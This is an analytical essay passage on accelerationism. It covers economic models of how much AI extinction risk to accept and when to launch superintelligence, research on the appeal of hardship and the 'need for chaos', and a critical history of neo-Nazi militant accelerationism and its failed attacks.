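With a gamma of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a gamma of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the AI were twice as dangerous, they should never switch it on at either gamma, because growth divided by risk would be five and life is already worth more than that.

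A gamma of 2 makes people so cautious because it caps well-being. On Jones's scale, where death counts as zero, an average American is now at 6, and infinite wealth would raise them only to 7. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a planner with a gamma above 1 tolerates very little existential risk, however fast the economy grows.

In Jones's second model, people decide once whether to adopt the AI, and all the risk comes at the moment they adopt it. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. Halved mortality means life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

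| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life makes far more difference than infinite wealth when gamma is 2 or 3. Jones assumes that people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, so a life is worth 50 times one year of it. If the chance of dying falls to half a per cent, a life is worth about 67 times one year. People could accept a 25 per cent risk for this gain alone, since a 75 per cent chance of 67 is worth 50. This supports e/acc arguments about curing diseases more than those about abundance.

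When Jones puts more weight on the future in the model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, much as Bostrom would expect. Surprisingly, it rises above 90 per cent if AI also halves mortality, because all later generations live longer too.

The second result assumes that the only choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If people could wait 50 years and then get the same long lives at a much lower risk, nearly all future generations would still benefit, and waiting would be better. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower, but leaves this option out of his calculations. Houlden's (2024) summary and extension of Jones's paper, also called *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the possibility of pausing. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that some pauses are worthwhile.

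### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), 23 years after *Astronomical Waste*. In the new paper he counts only people who already exist, and his conclusion is much more favourable to speed. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He writes that if nobody builds it, everyone now alive will die anyway.

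Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

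People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and calculates the wait that gives people the most years of life on average:

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
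| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. Waiting is often pointless if the work is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if the work is very fast.

The results also depend on how people value their future. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If people also value each extra year of a very long life somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is just over a year.

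Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing before they release it fully. He expects safety work to go fastest at that point, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. The best pause is often a few months or a little over a year. An e/acc supporter would like the advice to move quickly, while an ameliorist would like the pause before full release.

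One simplification in the model strongly favours speed. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, because at that constant rate people live 40 more years on average. But the actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, since most people are young enough to have decades left. For a short delay, the model therefore overstates the number of deaths more than threefold.

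With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, changing m₀ to 0.75 per cent lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, but still years rather than months, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

A little concern for future generations has a similar effect. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. This again lengthened the wait from eight months to about eleven years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

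Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model leaves out future generations. He also thinks it ignores what people want, since most would refuse even a small risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, and that he was working out what follows from one moral view without endorsing it.

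### What the two sides dispute

Supporters of e/acc and ameliorists could accept the same formula and still disagree, because they would put different numbers into it, most obviously for the size of the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. If the risk is 5 per cent, a year's delay has to remove about a seventh of it to be worthwhile. The founders of e/acc dismiss the danger of extinction, and if they are right, almost any delay loses more lives than it saves. A commenter defending acceleration in the discussion of Bostrom's paper admitted that the case depends "in large part on the risk being low".

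They also disagree about whether delay would make AI safer. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early to be useful, drive research into secret military projects, or let faster chips accumulate so that progress is more sudden when it resumes. An ameliorist can answer that these are reasons to design the pause well and use the time for testing. Still, if nobody learns anything during a year of delay, 60 million lives are lost for no benefit.

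Spending on safety may reduce the risk without delaying AI. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones calculates that in most cases it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to make AI safer, even if future generations count for nothing. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount averaged slightly more than 8 per cent across ten million simulations, but was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work. E/acc supporters who want reliable AI have little reason to object to safety research, although they might object to the taxes that fund it.

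The calculations also assume that humanity can decide together when to launch. In practice, a company that waits may let a rival launch first. Suppose a careful company could cut the risk from its AI from 10 to 8 per cent by waiting a year, but there is an even chance that a careless rival will launch in the meantime with a 12 per cent risk. The overall risk is still 10 per cent, so waiting does not reduce it, and if the rival does hold back, people die during the delay.

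Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which a leading developer launches despite an expected loss because it fears a rival's victory more. Verdon concludes that a pause would fail because countries would cheat. Ameliorists conclude that companies and governments need an agreement they can verify, since a company that waits alone may achieve very little.

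### Why collapse fails the same test

None of these calculations supports wanting society to collapse. Suppose a collapse killed 5 per cent of the world's people and set AI back by 20 years. At today's death rate, about another 15 per cent would die during those years, so the collapse would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 20 percentage points to save lives overall. It would probably reduce the risk by much less, because safety researchers also need working laboratories. When people rebuilt the technology, they might know no more about controlling it than they do now.

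Someone who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone might welcome any delay, even one caused by societal collapse, since 20 more years of life would be better than none. But an agreement to stop would provide those years without the deaths from a collapse, and would let people use the time for research.

A temporary collapse looks less important if future people count, because a lost century is very short compared with billions of years. But nobody can know in advance that a collapse will be temporary. By Bostrom's estimate, a 1 per cent chance that humanity never recovered would be as bad as a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote in the same online discussion that a nuclear war or a global breakdown of order could be devastating for people now alive, even if humanity eventually recovered.

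## The belief that hard times are good for a nation

Bostrom treats a breakdown of order as a loss of lives and time. Many people who have never heard of accelerationism think it can also have benefits. They believe that hardship makes a nation tough and united, that comfort makes it soft, and that a soft country might benefit from a bad decade or two.

This belief usually combines the claims that hardship improves character, that nations rise and decline in cycles, and that a collapse would clear the way for something better. None of these claims implies the others. Someone who thinks the war made their grandparents stronger can still regard the next war as avoidable. A historian who believes in cycles may dread the next downturn, and a revolutionary who wants the state to fall may have no opinion about how comfort affects character. If hardship does build character, that is an argument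 for conscription or strenuous hikes, which do much less harm than a national collapse.

### From Ibn Khaldun to a meme

Ibn Khaldun, a North African judge and diplomat, gave one of the earliest and most careful versions of this belief. In the *Muqaddimah* (1377), he argued that dynasties kept falling to poorer people from the desert because those people had stronger *asabiyya*, or group solidarity. Desert tribes had no walls or police, so their members survived only if relatives would fight for one another. Such a tribe could defeat a richer city whose people had left their defence to others, and the tribe's leader would then found a dynasty.

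The dynasty's success led to its decline. The ruler came to see his kinsmen as rivals and replaced them with hired soldiers. Taxes rose to pay for soldiers and palaces, trade shrank, and eventually revenue fell. The founder's grandchildren had luxury but no loyal tribe behind them, and another tribe arrived from the desert. Ibn Khaldun thought this usually took three generations of about forty years each. Much of his explanation concerns loyalty and public finance, so it does not depend on poor people being braver.

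Ibn Khaldun expected ruling dynasties to fall, but he did not want them to. He thought crafts and learning needed cities, and he spent much of his life working for such dynasties. In 1401 he met the conqueror Timur outside Damascus, and he later called the burning of the city's great mosque an abominable deed.

William Strauss and Neil Howe applied a cycle to modern America in *The Fourth Turning* (1997). They argue that history repeats every 80 to 100 years in four "turnings" of about twenty years each, the last of which is a crisis. They attribute the cycle to how each generation grows up. Children of a crisis become adults who value order, their own children rebel against it, and institutions weaken. When the next crisis comes, a new generation is ready to rebuild them. They counted the American Revolution, the Civil War, and the period spanning the Depression and the Second World War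 as crises, and expected another to begin around 2005 and end around 2026.

Three American crises are weak evidence for a cycle, although the crash of 2008 makes this look like a good forecast. Strauss and Howe date the start of the crises to 1773, 1860 and 1929, which are 87 and 69 years apart. The Civil War did not produce the heroic generation that the theory requires, and they treated this as an anomaly. In 2023 Howe moved the predicted end of the present crisis to the early 2030s.

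Strauss and Howe warned that a crisis could end in disaster, but they also thought that societies finally dealt with their biggest problems during crises. A reader can easily go from expecting a crisis to looking forward to it.

The most popular version comes from *Those Who Remain* (2016), a novel by G. Michael Hopf set after the collapse of the United States. The saying begins "Hard times create strong men". Strong men then create good times, good times create weak men, and weak men bring back hard times. Online it usually appears over four pictures, at least one of which shows decadent Romans. It leaves out the kinsmen, mercenaries and taxes of Ibn Khaldun's account. It also doesn't specify how long a stage lasts or how to recognise a weak man before the hard times arrive, so almost any history fits it.

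Believing in cycles can even make someone an ameliorist. The Greek historian Polybius described a sequence in which monarchy turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule. Ferguson, in *Democracy Wars*, accepts a version of this cycle and expects democracy to decay when the middle class becomes poor and insecure. He therefore wants to spread household wealth more widely, and criticises accelerationists for being ready to replace democracy.

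### Whether hard societies beat rich ones

The historian Bret Devereaux calls this set of ideas the "Fremen Mirage", after the desert warriors who conquer an interstellar empire in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. In *The Fremen Mirage, Part I* (2020), a post on his blog ACOUP, he breaks it into four claims: harsh conditions make people tougher, tougher people fight better, they therefore conquer their richer neighbours, and then they grow soft and are conquered in turn. Devereaux thinks fighting is a poor measure of a society, but he accepts it for the sake of argument and looks at who won.

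His main evidence is the spread of farming. Farmers spread out from the places where farming began and pushed most hunter-gatherers onto worse land, largely because farmers outnumbered them. If hard living won wars, the hunter-gatherers should have overrun the first farmers, who were richer and more settled. The hunter-gatherers who held out longest in Europe lived on coasts with enough food to support a population that could resist until it took up farming itself.

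The earliest states followed a similar pattern, forming in rich, crowded farming regions such as Egypt and Mesopotamia. They had specialised workers, bureaucrats and very wealthy rulers, all of which the meme associates with weakness, yet they could raise larger armies than the tribes around them. Their neighbours either came under their rule or built states of their own. Herders in deserts and on the steppe stayed independent, but Devereaux thinks the land usually protected them more than their fighting skill did. Armies from farming states could not feed themselves there, so in his account the nomads could lose far more often than they won and still retreat and try again.

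Some readers replied under the post that he had taken the meme too literally, and that decadence affects rulers, not soldiers. One gave the example of the emperor Justinian, whose troops were excellent. Because earlier generals had rebelled, he often divided command among several generals, who quarrelled, and the war in Italy lasted so long that the country was a wasteland by the time he won it. This argument is much closer to Ibn Khaldun's than to Hopf's. But another reader pointed out that nobody calls it decadence when tribal chiefs quarrel.

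A better reply is that nomads' rare victories had enormous effects. The Mongols conquered China and much of the Middle East, and the Manchus, from beyond China's northern frontier, ruled the country for more than 250 years. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, counted more than sixty very large empires before 1800 and found that over 90 per cent arose in or next to the belt of dry land that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. He attributes this to nomads and farmers threatening each other, so that both had to unite on a larger scale.

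Devereaux is therefore right that poverty does not generally make a society strong, but a dangerous neighbour may well make it more united. Even this lesson applies mostly to the past, because industrial armies depend on factories and money. Russia had very hard times in the 1990s. Its output fell by about two-fifths, and men's life expectancy dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. In 1996 the Russian army lost a war to Chechnya, a region of about a million people.

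The evidence on character is mixed too. A review of field studies by Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues (2016) found that people who had lived through wartime violence tended to join more local groups and behave more cooperatively. This supports the idea that hardship brings people together, though the effect seems to be strongest towards members of their own group. The economists Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo found that Americans who had been young adults during a recession were more likely to think that success depends on luck and to want the government to redistribute income. Those views may be sensible, but they are not what admirers of the meme mean by strength.

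Praise of hardship also tends to come from comfortable people. ACOUP's *The Fremen Mirage, Interlude* (2020) mentions the Roman writer Tacitus, who claimed that the Germans were strictly monogamous and punished adultery harshly. Tacitus was a wealthy senator, and his description of the Germans was also a complaint about Rome.

### Who gains when a state falls

A collapse could still clear the way for something better. Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, makes the best recent case for this in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He distinguishes civilisations built on cooperation from "Goliaths", which are built on domination. According to *Why societal collapse might not be the catastrophe we imagine* (Toohey, 2025), Kemp argues that past collapses often benefited the poorest 99 per cent. One of his examples is that people in Europe grew taller after the fall of Rome. Peasants no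 longer paid imperial taxes, and fewer people lived in crowded, unhealthy cities.

Skeletons like these are good evidence about people who lived after a collapse, but they do not show how many people were missing. Suppose 90 families share 900 acres, and war and famine kill 30 of the families. The remaining 60 families now have 15 acres each instead of 10. They eat better, their children grow taller, and an archaeologist will find that average living standards rose by half.

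The rulers of Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi, practised human sacrifice, and many of its people may have been glad to see them go. But Collapse of Industrial Civilization's *Collapse, Authoritarianism and Overpopulation* (2025), a summary of Kemp's book, reports that the population halved within a century. Some people must have moved away, and nobody knows how many died. Rome's fall also left survivors worse off in some ways. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins has pointed out that good pottery and tiled roofs became rare in much of the western empire, and that cattle got smaller.

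In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel found that large reductions in inequality have nearly always come from wars that mobilise whole populations, violent revolutions, state collapse or deadly plagues. After the Black Death killed a third or more of the English, labour became scarce and real wages roughly doubled over the following century. In Japan, the richest 1 per cent's share of income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945, while the war killed some three million Japanese and many more people in the countries Japan had invaded.

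Someone who cares only about equality could take this as an argument for disaster. Scheidel ends the book by telling such readers to be careful what they wish for. His examples also support the case for collapse less than they seem to. Japan's inequality fell under a state that tightly controlled rents, wages and dividends, so collapse explains little of the fall. When states fail, inequality often falls because the rich lose what they had stolen or inherited, and the poor may gain nothing.

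Scheidel made a more favourable argument about the long run in *Escape from Rome* (2019). No later empire reunited Europe, so its many states had to compete, and he thinks this competition eventually made the industrial revolution possible. If he is right, the fall of Rome was one of the best things that ever happened to humanity. But the benefits came about 1,300 years, or some forty generations, after the western empire ended in 476, and no one who hoped for its fall could have foreseen them.

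Kemp does not want a modern collapse. In the Roman Empire roughly four in five people worked on the land, so most people could still grow food when the government disappeared. In Britain today only about one in a hundred people work on the land. Kemp also fears what failing governments might do with nuclear weapons. He hopes to weaken Goliaths by expanding democracy and spreading wealth more widely, which makes him an ameliorist about the future even though he has some sympathy for past collapses.

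### Who wants institutions to burn

Some people do say they want a collapse. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, measured this wish in eight American surveys with 10,921 participants between 2018 and 2022. They call it the "need for chaos", a wish to tear down the existing order so that something new can begin. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate statements such as those about burning society to the ground or sometimes wanting to destroy beautiful things. Another was that they could not think about political and social institutions without thinking "just let them all burn".

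Most people rejected these statements. The average score in the first survey was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in an early report on the research, Salon (2019) said that 24 per cent wanted society burned to the ground and 40 per cent thought institutions were beyond repair and had to be torn down.

Results from later polls vary widely. In September 2024, one in five Americans agreed with "just let them all burn", according to the McCourtney Institute for Democracy's *American institutions? 1 in 5 say “let them burn”*. Nearly a third of adults under 28 agreed, compared with 13 per cent of baby boomers. Five months later, 29 per cent agreed in another poll, according to Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'*. Only 7 per cent agreed strongly, and another 28 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. In the same poll, 14 per cent wanted American society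 burned to the ground.

Reported support depends heavily on how neutral answers are counted. Introducing an interview with Arceneaux in *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?*, Elwood (2021) says that around 40 per cent "either agreed with or did not disagree with" such statements. Counting the 2025 poll that way would raise its figure from 29 to 57 per cent.

Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, tried to find out whether everyone who agrees wants the same thing. They surveyed 12,250 people and used a statistical method that groups them by their pattern of answers:

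| Country | High chaos | Rebuilders | Medium chaos | Low chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 10% | 17% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 13% | 15% | 70% |
| Canada | 10% | 8% | 16% | 66% |
| Australia | 8% | 11% | 21% | 60% |

The high-chaos group agreed with almost every statement, including that they get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. These people come closest to treating collapse as good in itself. The rebuilders were hostile to institutions but did not enjoy destruction, so for them collapse seems to be a means to an end. But their hostility was mild. They averaged 4.4 out of 7 on letting institutions burn, where 4 is neutral, and slightly below 4 on burning down society.

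The division may also be less neat than it looks in the table. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, tested a translation on 817 people and found separate factors for enjoying destruction and for wanting chaos in order to rebuild, but the two were strongly correlated.

### What predicts the wish for chaos

Petersen and his colleagues expected the wish for chaos to come from a strong desire for status combined with a feeling of rejection, and their results fit this. People scored higher on the wish for chaos if they would take risks to gain status, felt lonely or placed themselves low on the social ladder. The desire for status made much more difference among lonely people than among others, for whom it made little. Fear of losing one's own place in society predicted the wish for chaos better than worry about the standing of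 one's group.

Black men had the highest average score, at 0.30, and white women the lowest, at 0.22. White men averaged 0.25, but the link between most worries about status and the wish for chaos was strongest among them. People can feel low in status without being poor. In *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux told Science News that in surveys around the 2024 election, people who thought they had high status also scored higher, perhaps because they feared losing it.

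Petersen and colleagues conclude that chaos-seekers hope to rise when the present order falls, rather than to build a better society for everyone. Ibn Khaldun's account suggests that they would be likely to do badly. In his account the winners are tightly knit groups whose members will die for one another, whereas the typical chaos-seeker is lonely and would have no allies to rely on when policing broke down.

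It is hard to know how many respondents meant what they said. Ticking a box about burning down society is easy, and some people may find it funny. If 3 in every 100 British respondents had chosen the most outrageous answers as a joke, they could account for the country's entire high-chaos group. Arceneaux and his colleagues note that people in the medium-chaos group in the United States and Britain tended to admit that they did not always take surveys seriously, and mostly set this group aside.

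In one of the eight American surveys, Petersen's team kept only participants who said they never gave joking answers. Those with higher scores were still more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians of both parties. But the link was the weakest of any survey in that analysis, at 4 percentage points per standard deviation, compared with an average of about 10. The surveys also differed in other ways, so joking may not explain the gap.

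People's scores stayed fairly similar when the team questioned them again weeks or months later, which is unlikely if they were answering at random. High scorers also played more aggressively in a game with real money. Both results suggest that the scale measures something real, though perhaps general aggressiveness more than a considered wish for collapse. Surveys on political violence have a similar problem. Researchers at UC Santa Barbara think true support is closer to 7 per cent than to the 30 or 40 per cent some surveys suggest.

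### Elections after financial crises

In *Going to extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) studied how politics changed after financial crises in 20 advanced economies since 1870. They matched the results of more than 800 general elections with over 100 financial crises and with records of strikes, riots and demonstrations.

In a summary of their work, reposted by Naked Capitalism as *The Political Aftermath of Financial Crises* (2015), Funke and his colleagues report that the far-right vote rose by about a third on average in the five years after a crisis, so a party with 6 per cent of the vote would typically reach 8 per cent. The far left made no comparable gain. Government majorities also shrank, and parliaments split into more parties. They did not find these effects after normal recessions or after severe economic shocks that began outside the financial system, a ​result the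 economist Brad DeLong highlighted in *Must-Read* (2015).

One possible reason for the difference is that voters can blame particular people for a banking crisis, while a drought or an oil shock looks like bad luck. Voters also resent it when governments rescue the banks. The far right blames foreigners and corrupt elites, as it did in the 1930s and after 2008.

Many of the crises happened together, so they are not independent tests, and the sample is effectively smaller than it sounds. Countries that crashed in the early 1930s or in 2008 were reacting to the same events and following each other's politics. Individual countries also differed widely from the average. After 2008 the radical left came to power in Greece, and in the 1930s Sweden's Social Democrats began more than forty years in government.

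Still, the results weigh against the socialist hope that a crash will win people over to socialism. The Nazis, the German Communists' rivals, gained unusually many votes, but the far right usually gains after a crash. People who were young in a recession may lean left for the rest of their lives, as Giuliano and Spilimbergo found, but this will not decide the next election.

The far right has more reason to hope for a financial crisis, but an extra 2 per cent of the vote rarely brings a party to power, and the political effects had mostly faded after ten years. Parties that gain votes this way also want to govern a working state. A few more seats in parliament do little for people who want the state to disappear, which is one reason some far-right groups have given up on elections and turned to violence.

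A crisis sets back both ameliorists and supporters of e/acc. A government facing a divided parliament and street protests will find it harder to run a careful experiment or approve a new power station. A crisis may create an opening for reform, as the Depression did in Sweden, but it also makes most governments less able to carry out reforms.

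## Neo-Nazi accelerationism and the use of violence to cause collapse

Militant accelerationists are the part of the far right that has given up on elections. They want the state to fall, and think terrorism can bring it down. Kriner, in *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism*, defines the doctrine as a set of tactics that put pressure on hidden divisions in society, often through violence, so that society collapses sooner. Its followers disagree about a good deal, but the neo-Nazis among them generally accept these claims:

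1. Modern society is beyond saving, and its collapse has already begun.
2. Elections cannot help white people, because their enemies (usually Jews, in the conspiracy theories that militants believe) control the institutions.
3. Gradual change and comfort prevent a revolution by giving people something to lose.
4. Militants should therefore make every conflict worse, above all conflict between races.
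5. Attacks will lead to revenge and harsh policing, which will lead to more attacks, until the government can no longer keep order.
6. The white survivors will then build a state for white people only.

In September 2024 an American prosecutor described much the same aims when she announced charges against two alleged leaders of a militant network. According to KQED's *Elk Grove Woman Led Neo-Nazi Terror Group*, she said they wanted to "ignite a race war", speed up the collapse of a government they thought hopelessly corrupt, and bring about a white ethnostate.

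Noys's 2010 definition of accelerationism as *politique du pire* (the politics of the worst) fits neo-Nazi accelerationists much better than the French philosophers he had in mind. They see a reform that helps white workers as a setback. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 told other fascists not to try to improve white people's lives, arguing that only instability would bring change.

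Militants say much more about the collapse than about the ethnostate. Cooter, in *When the Means are the End*, finds that they have no clear or shared picture of the better future they expect, and that violence and chaos matter more to them than what follows. Kriner also thinks they put collapse first, since they try to recruit jihadists, anarchists and Black liberationists as well as neo-Nazis. During the Iran War of 2026, some sided with the Islamic Republic. Allen (2026), in *‘From the Belly of the Beast!’*, doubts that all of them were sincere, and notes that others regarded both governments as enemies of the white state they want to build from the ruins.

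### Why earlier fascists wanted the state

Mussolini and Hitler despised democracy and used violence extensively, but they wanted to take over the state. The king of Italy appointed Mussolini prime minister in October 1922, while his followers were marching on Rome. Hitler tried to seize power by force in Munich in 1923, failed, and then spent years competing in elections. Both inherited working police forces, courts and railways, which they needed to run their dictatorships.

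According to Mattias Gardell, a Swedish scholar of the far right, militant accelerationists think the nation has decayed so far that it must die before it can be reborn. They no longer believe that fascists can save it by governing it. Although the movement claims to be defending the white race, its members expect most ordinary white people to die as well, and think they deserve it for letting things get so bad.

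The Southern Poverty Law Center's *'There Is No Political Solution'* (2020) defines white supremacist accelerationists by their belief that violence is the only way to reach their political goals. A neo-Nazi who runs for the local council may want the same ethnostate without being an accelerationist.

Some militants also have a religious reason to expect a better order after the collapse. The Italian writer Julius Evola combined fascism with Traditionalism, a movement that had borrowed the Hindu idea of cyclical time. His followers believe that humanity is living in a dark age, the Kali Yuga, and that an apocalyptic war will end it and restore a racially pure society of castes. They see it as their job to hasten the war. Evidence about what usually happens after a state collapses is unlikely to change their minds, because they think the cycle of ages makes the new order inevitable.

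### From *Siege* to Christchurch

The idea dates from about 1974, when Joseph Tommasi, an American neo-Nazi, founded the National Socialist Liberation Front after leaving a larger Nazi party. He had decided that white Americans would never support Nazis, so he stopped trying to win them over and called for "destruction and disorder" as a way of heightening the contradictions, a phrase Marxists also use. A member of his old party shot him dead in 1975.

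James Mason, an associate of Tommasi's, developed the argument in the 1980s in a newsletter called *Siege*, which became a book in the early 1990s. It had few readers at first. Other neo-Nazis were already trying to start a race war without calling themselves accelerationists. Lê's *The no-human future* gives as examples the Order, an American group of the 1980s, and the man who set off nail bombs in London in 1999.

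Mason found a much larger audience through Iron March, a web forum active from 2011 to 2017. *The Iron March Forum and the Evolution of the Skull Mask* describes it as a closed social space for young neo-fascists who did not fit well into established organisations. They formed a shared identity online, then looked for each other in person and set up local groups. The best known was Atomwaffen Division, whose members promoted *Siege* and took advice from Mason. The Southern Poverty Law Center reported in 2020 that prosecutors and others had accused Atomwaffen members of several murders since 2017.

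In March 2019 the Christchurch gunman published a manifesto with a section on accelerationism, which brought the word to the attention of security agencies around the world. A New Zealand royal commission on the attack concluded that the gunman had acted alone.

Researchers cannot always tell whether a killer accepted the doctrine or only copied its style. The gunman who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 took much of his manifesto from the Christchurch gunman's. But Kriner, Barbarossa and Bernardo (2024), in *Behind the Skull Mask*, did not find the usual signs of accelerationism and concluded that he was not explicitly acting as an accelerationist. Counts of accelerationist attacks therefore depend partly on how researchers classify such cases.

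### The Terrorgram prosecution

After Christchurch, many neo-Nazis moved to the messaging app Telegram. Some of their channels formed a loose network called Terrorgram, whose members published manuals and honoured mass murderers as "saints". Kriner reports that sympathisers kept scoreboards of how many people each murderer had killed. Cooter sees this praise as a deliberate attempt to move people from complaining about society to attacking it.

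The network's best-known group was the Terrorgram Collective. The US Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* reports that Dallas Humber of California helped lead the Collective from July 2022 to September 2024. According to the department, she and others inspired and guided a shooting at an LGBT bar in Bratislava that killed two people, shootings at two Brazilian schools that killed four, and the stabbing of five people outside a Turkish mosque. The department also links them to plots against American energy facilities and an attempt to assassinate an Australian official. Humber pleaded guilty and was sentenced in December 2025.

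Matthew Allison of Idaho, whom prosecutors charged alongside her, has contested the case. He told reporters he was a video "artist" and would rely on the constitutional right to free speech, according to the US public broadcaster PBS. His lawyers described the chats as mostly chaotic exaggeration with no recognised leader. They later asked a judge to dismiss the case because the government had not paid them for almost four months, according to Raw Story's *Shutdown chaos could unleash accused terrorist boss back onto the streets*.

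The defence has a point that such networks are disorganised, but they can still cause murders. The Bratislava gunman thanked the Terrorgram Collective in his manifesto. It is harder to say whether he would have killed anyone without the group, and the same is true of most people who act after reading propaganda.

### Acceleration clubs

Other neo-Nazis organise in public. In 2020 Robert Rundo, an American neo-Nazi, proposed what he called White Nationalism 3.0, in which small local groups, known as Active Clubs, would meet for martial arts and weightlifting and keep their ideology in the background. According to Talking Points Memo's *‘Active Clubs’ Are White Supremacy’s New, Dangerous Frontier*, the number of chapters in the United States reportedly rose from 49 in 2023 to 78 in 2025.

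Militants have since adopted the Active Club format. GNET's *From Active Clubs to ‘Acceleration Clubs’* (2026), an article for a research network based at King's College London, examines Injekt Division, a neo-Nazi group that began calling its approach an "Acceleration Club". Police arrested its alleged founder in Texas in 2021 after he reportedly threatened a mass shooting, and a court later convicted him on firearms charges. The group became less active, then returned online in 2023 and to the streets of Pennsylvania in 2024.

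Injekt copied the fitness training, local activism and loose structure of the Active Clubs but denied belonging to their network. It also displayed Nazi symbols, whereas Rundo's model was to avoid them. The club was supposed to be the public face of an organisation that also had an underground wing. The evidence for this comes from Injekt's own Telegram posts, mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the underground wing may be a boast. If the wing exists, the club's open use of Nazi symbols would make it harder to hide by drawing attention to the organisation.

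### What the attacks achieved

Militants predict that attacks will start a race war and bring down the government. They have tried this several times in different countries:

| Attack or campaign | What the attackers hoped for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The Order, United States, 1983–84 | A race war | The leader died in a siege by the FBI, and most members went to prison |
| London nail bombs, 1999 | A race war | Police arrested the bomber within two weeks |
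| Christchurch, 2019 | Conflict over race, and over guns in America | New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons, and the gunman got life without parole |
| Terrorgram, 2022–24 | A race war and the fall of governments | Five countries banned or sanctioned the group, and a leader went to prison for 30 years |

The Christchurch gunman wrote that he had chosen guns partly to deepen the American argument about gun control, which he hoped would end in civil war. Cooter reports that some online groups still encourage shootings for this reason. After the attack, Americans continued to argue about guns much as before. New Zealand's parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic guns 26 days after the attack, and owners handed in more than 50,000 guns. Some owners complained about how much they were paid for them, but there was no uprising.

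The Christchurch attacker had also wanted to turn people against Muslims. Instead, thousands of New Zealanders attended vigils, and the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, which questions many of the same people every year, found that New Zealanders' warmth towards Muslims increased after the attack. A Sri Lankan minister claimed that the bombings of churches and hotels there a month later were revenge for Christchurch, which would have been the sort of retaliation militants want, but the bombers had been preparing for months, since before the Christchurch attack.

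Kriner writes that militants hope to start a "runaway feedback loop of social conflict". Like Land's loop of commerce and industry, it will run away only if each round is bigger than the last, so attacks would have to inspire more than one other each, on average. The Christchurch attack may have done this, since gunmen in California, Texas, Norway and New York all cited it, but most of their attacks had few imitators, if any. Even with enough imitators, a race war would also require another side that fights back.

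Cooter describes how two followers of the Boogaloo movement, which expected a second civil war in the United States, attacked security officers outside a federal building in 2020 in the hope of starting it. They did not succeed, although conditions seemed favorable. A pandemic had put millions of people out of work, protests against the police had spread to every state, and a bitter election was approaching.

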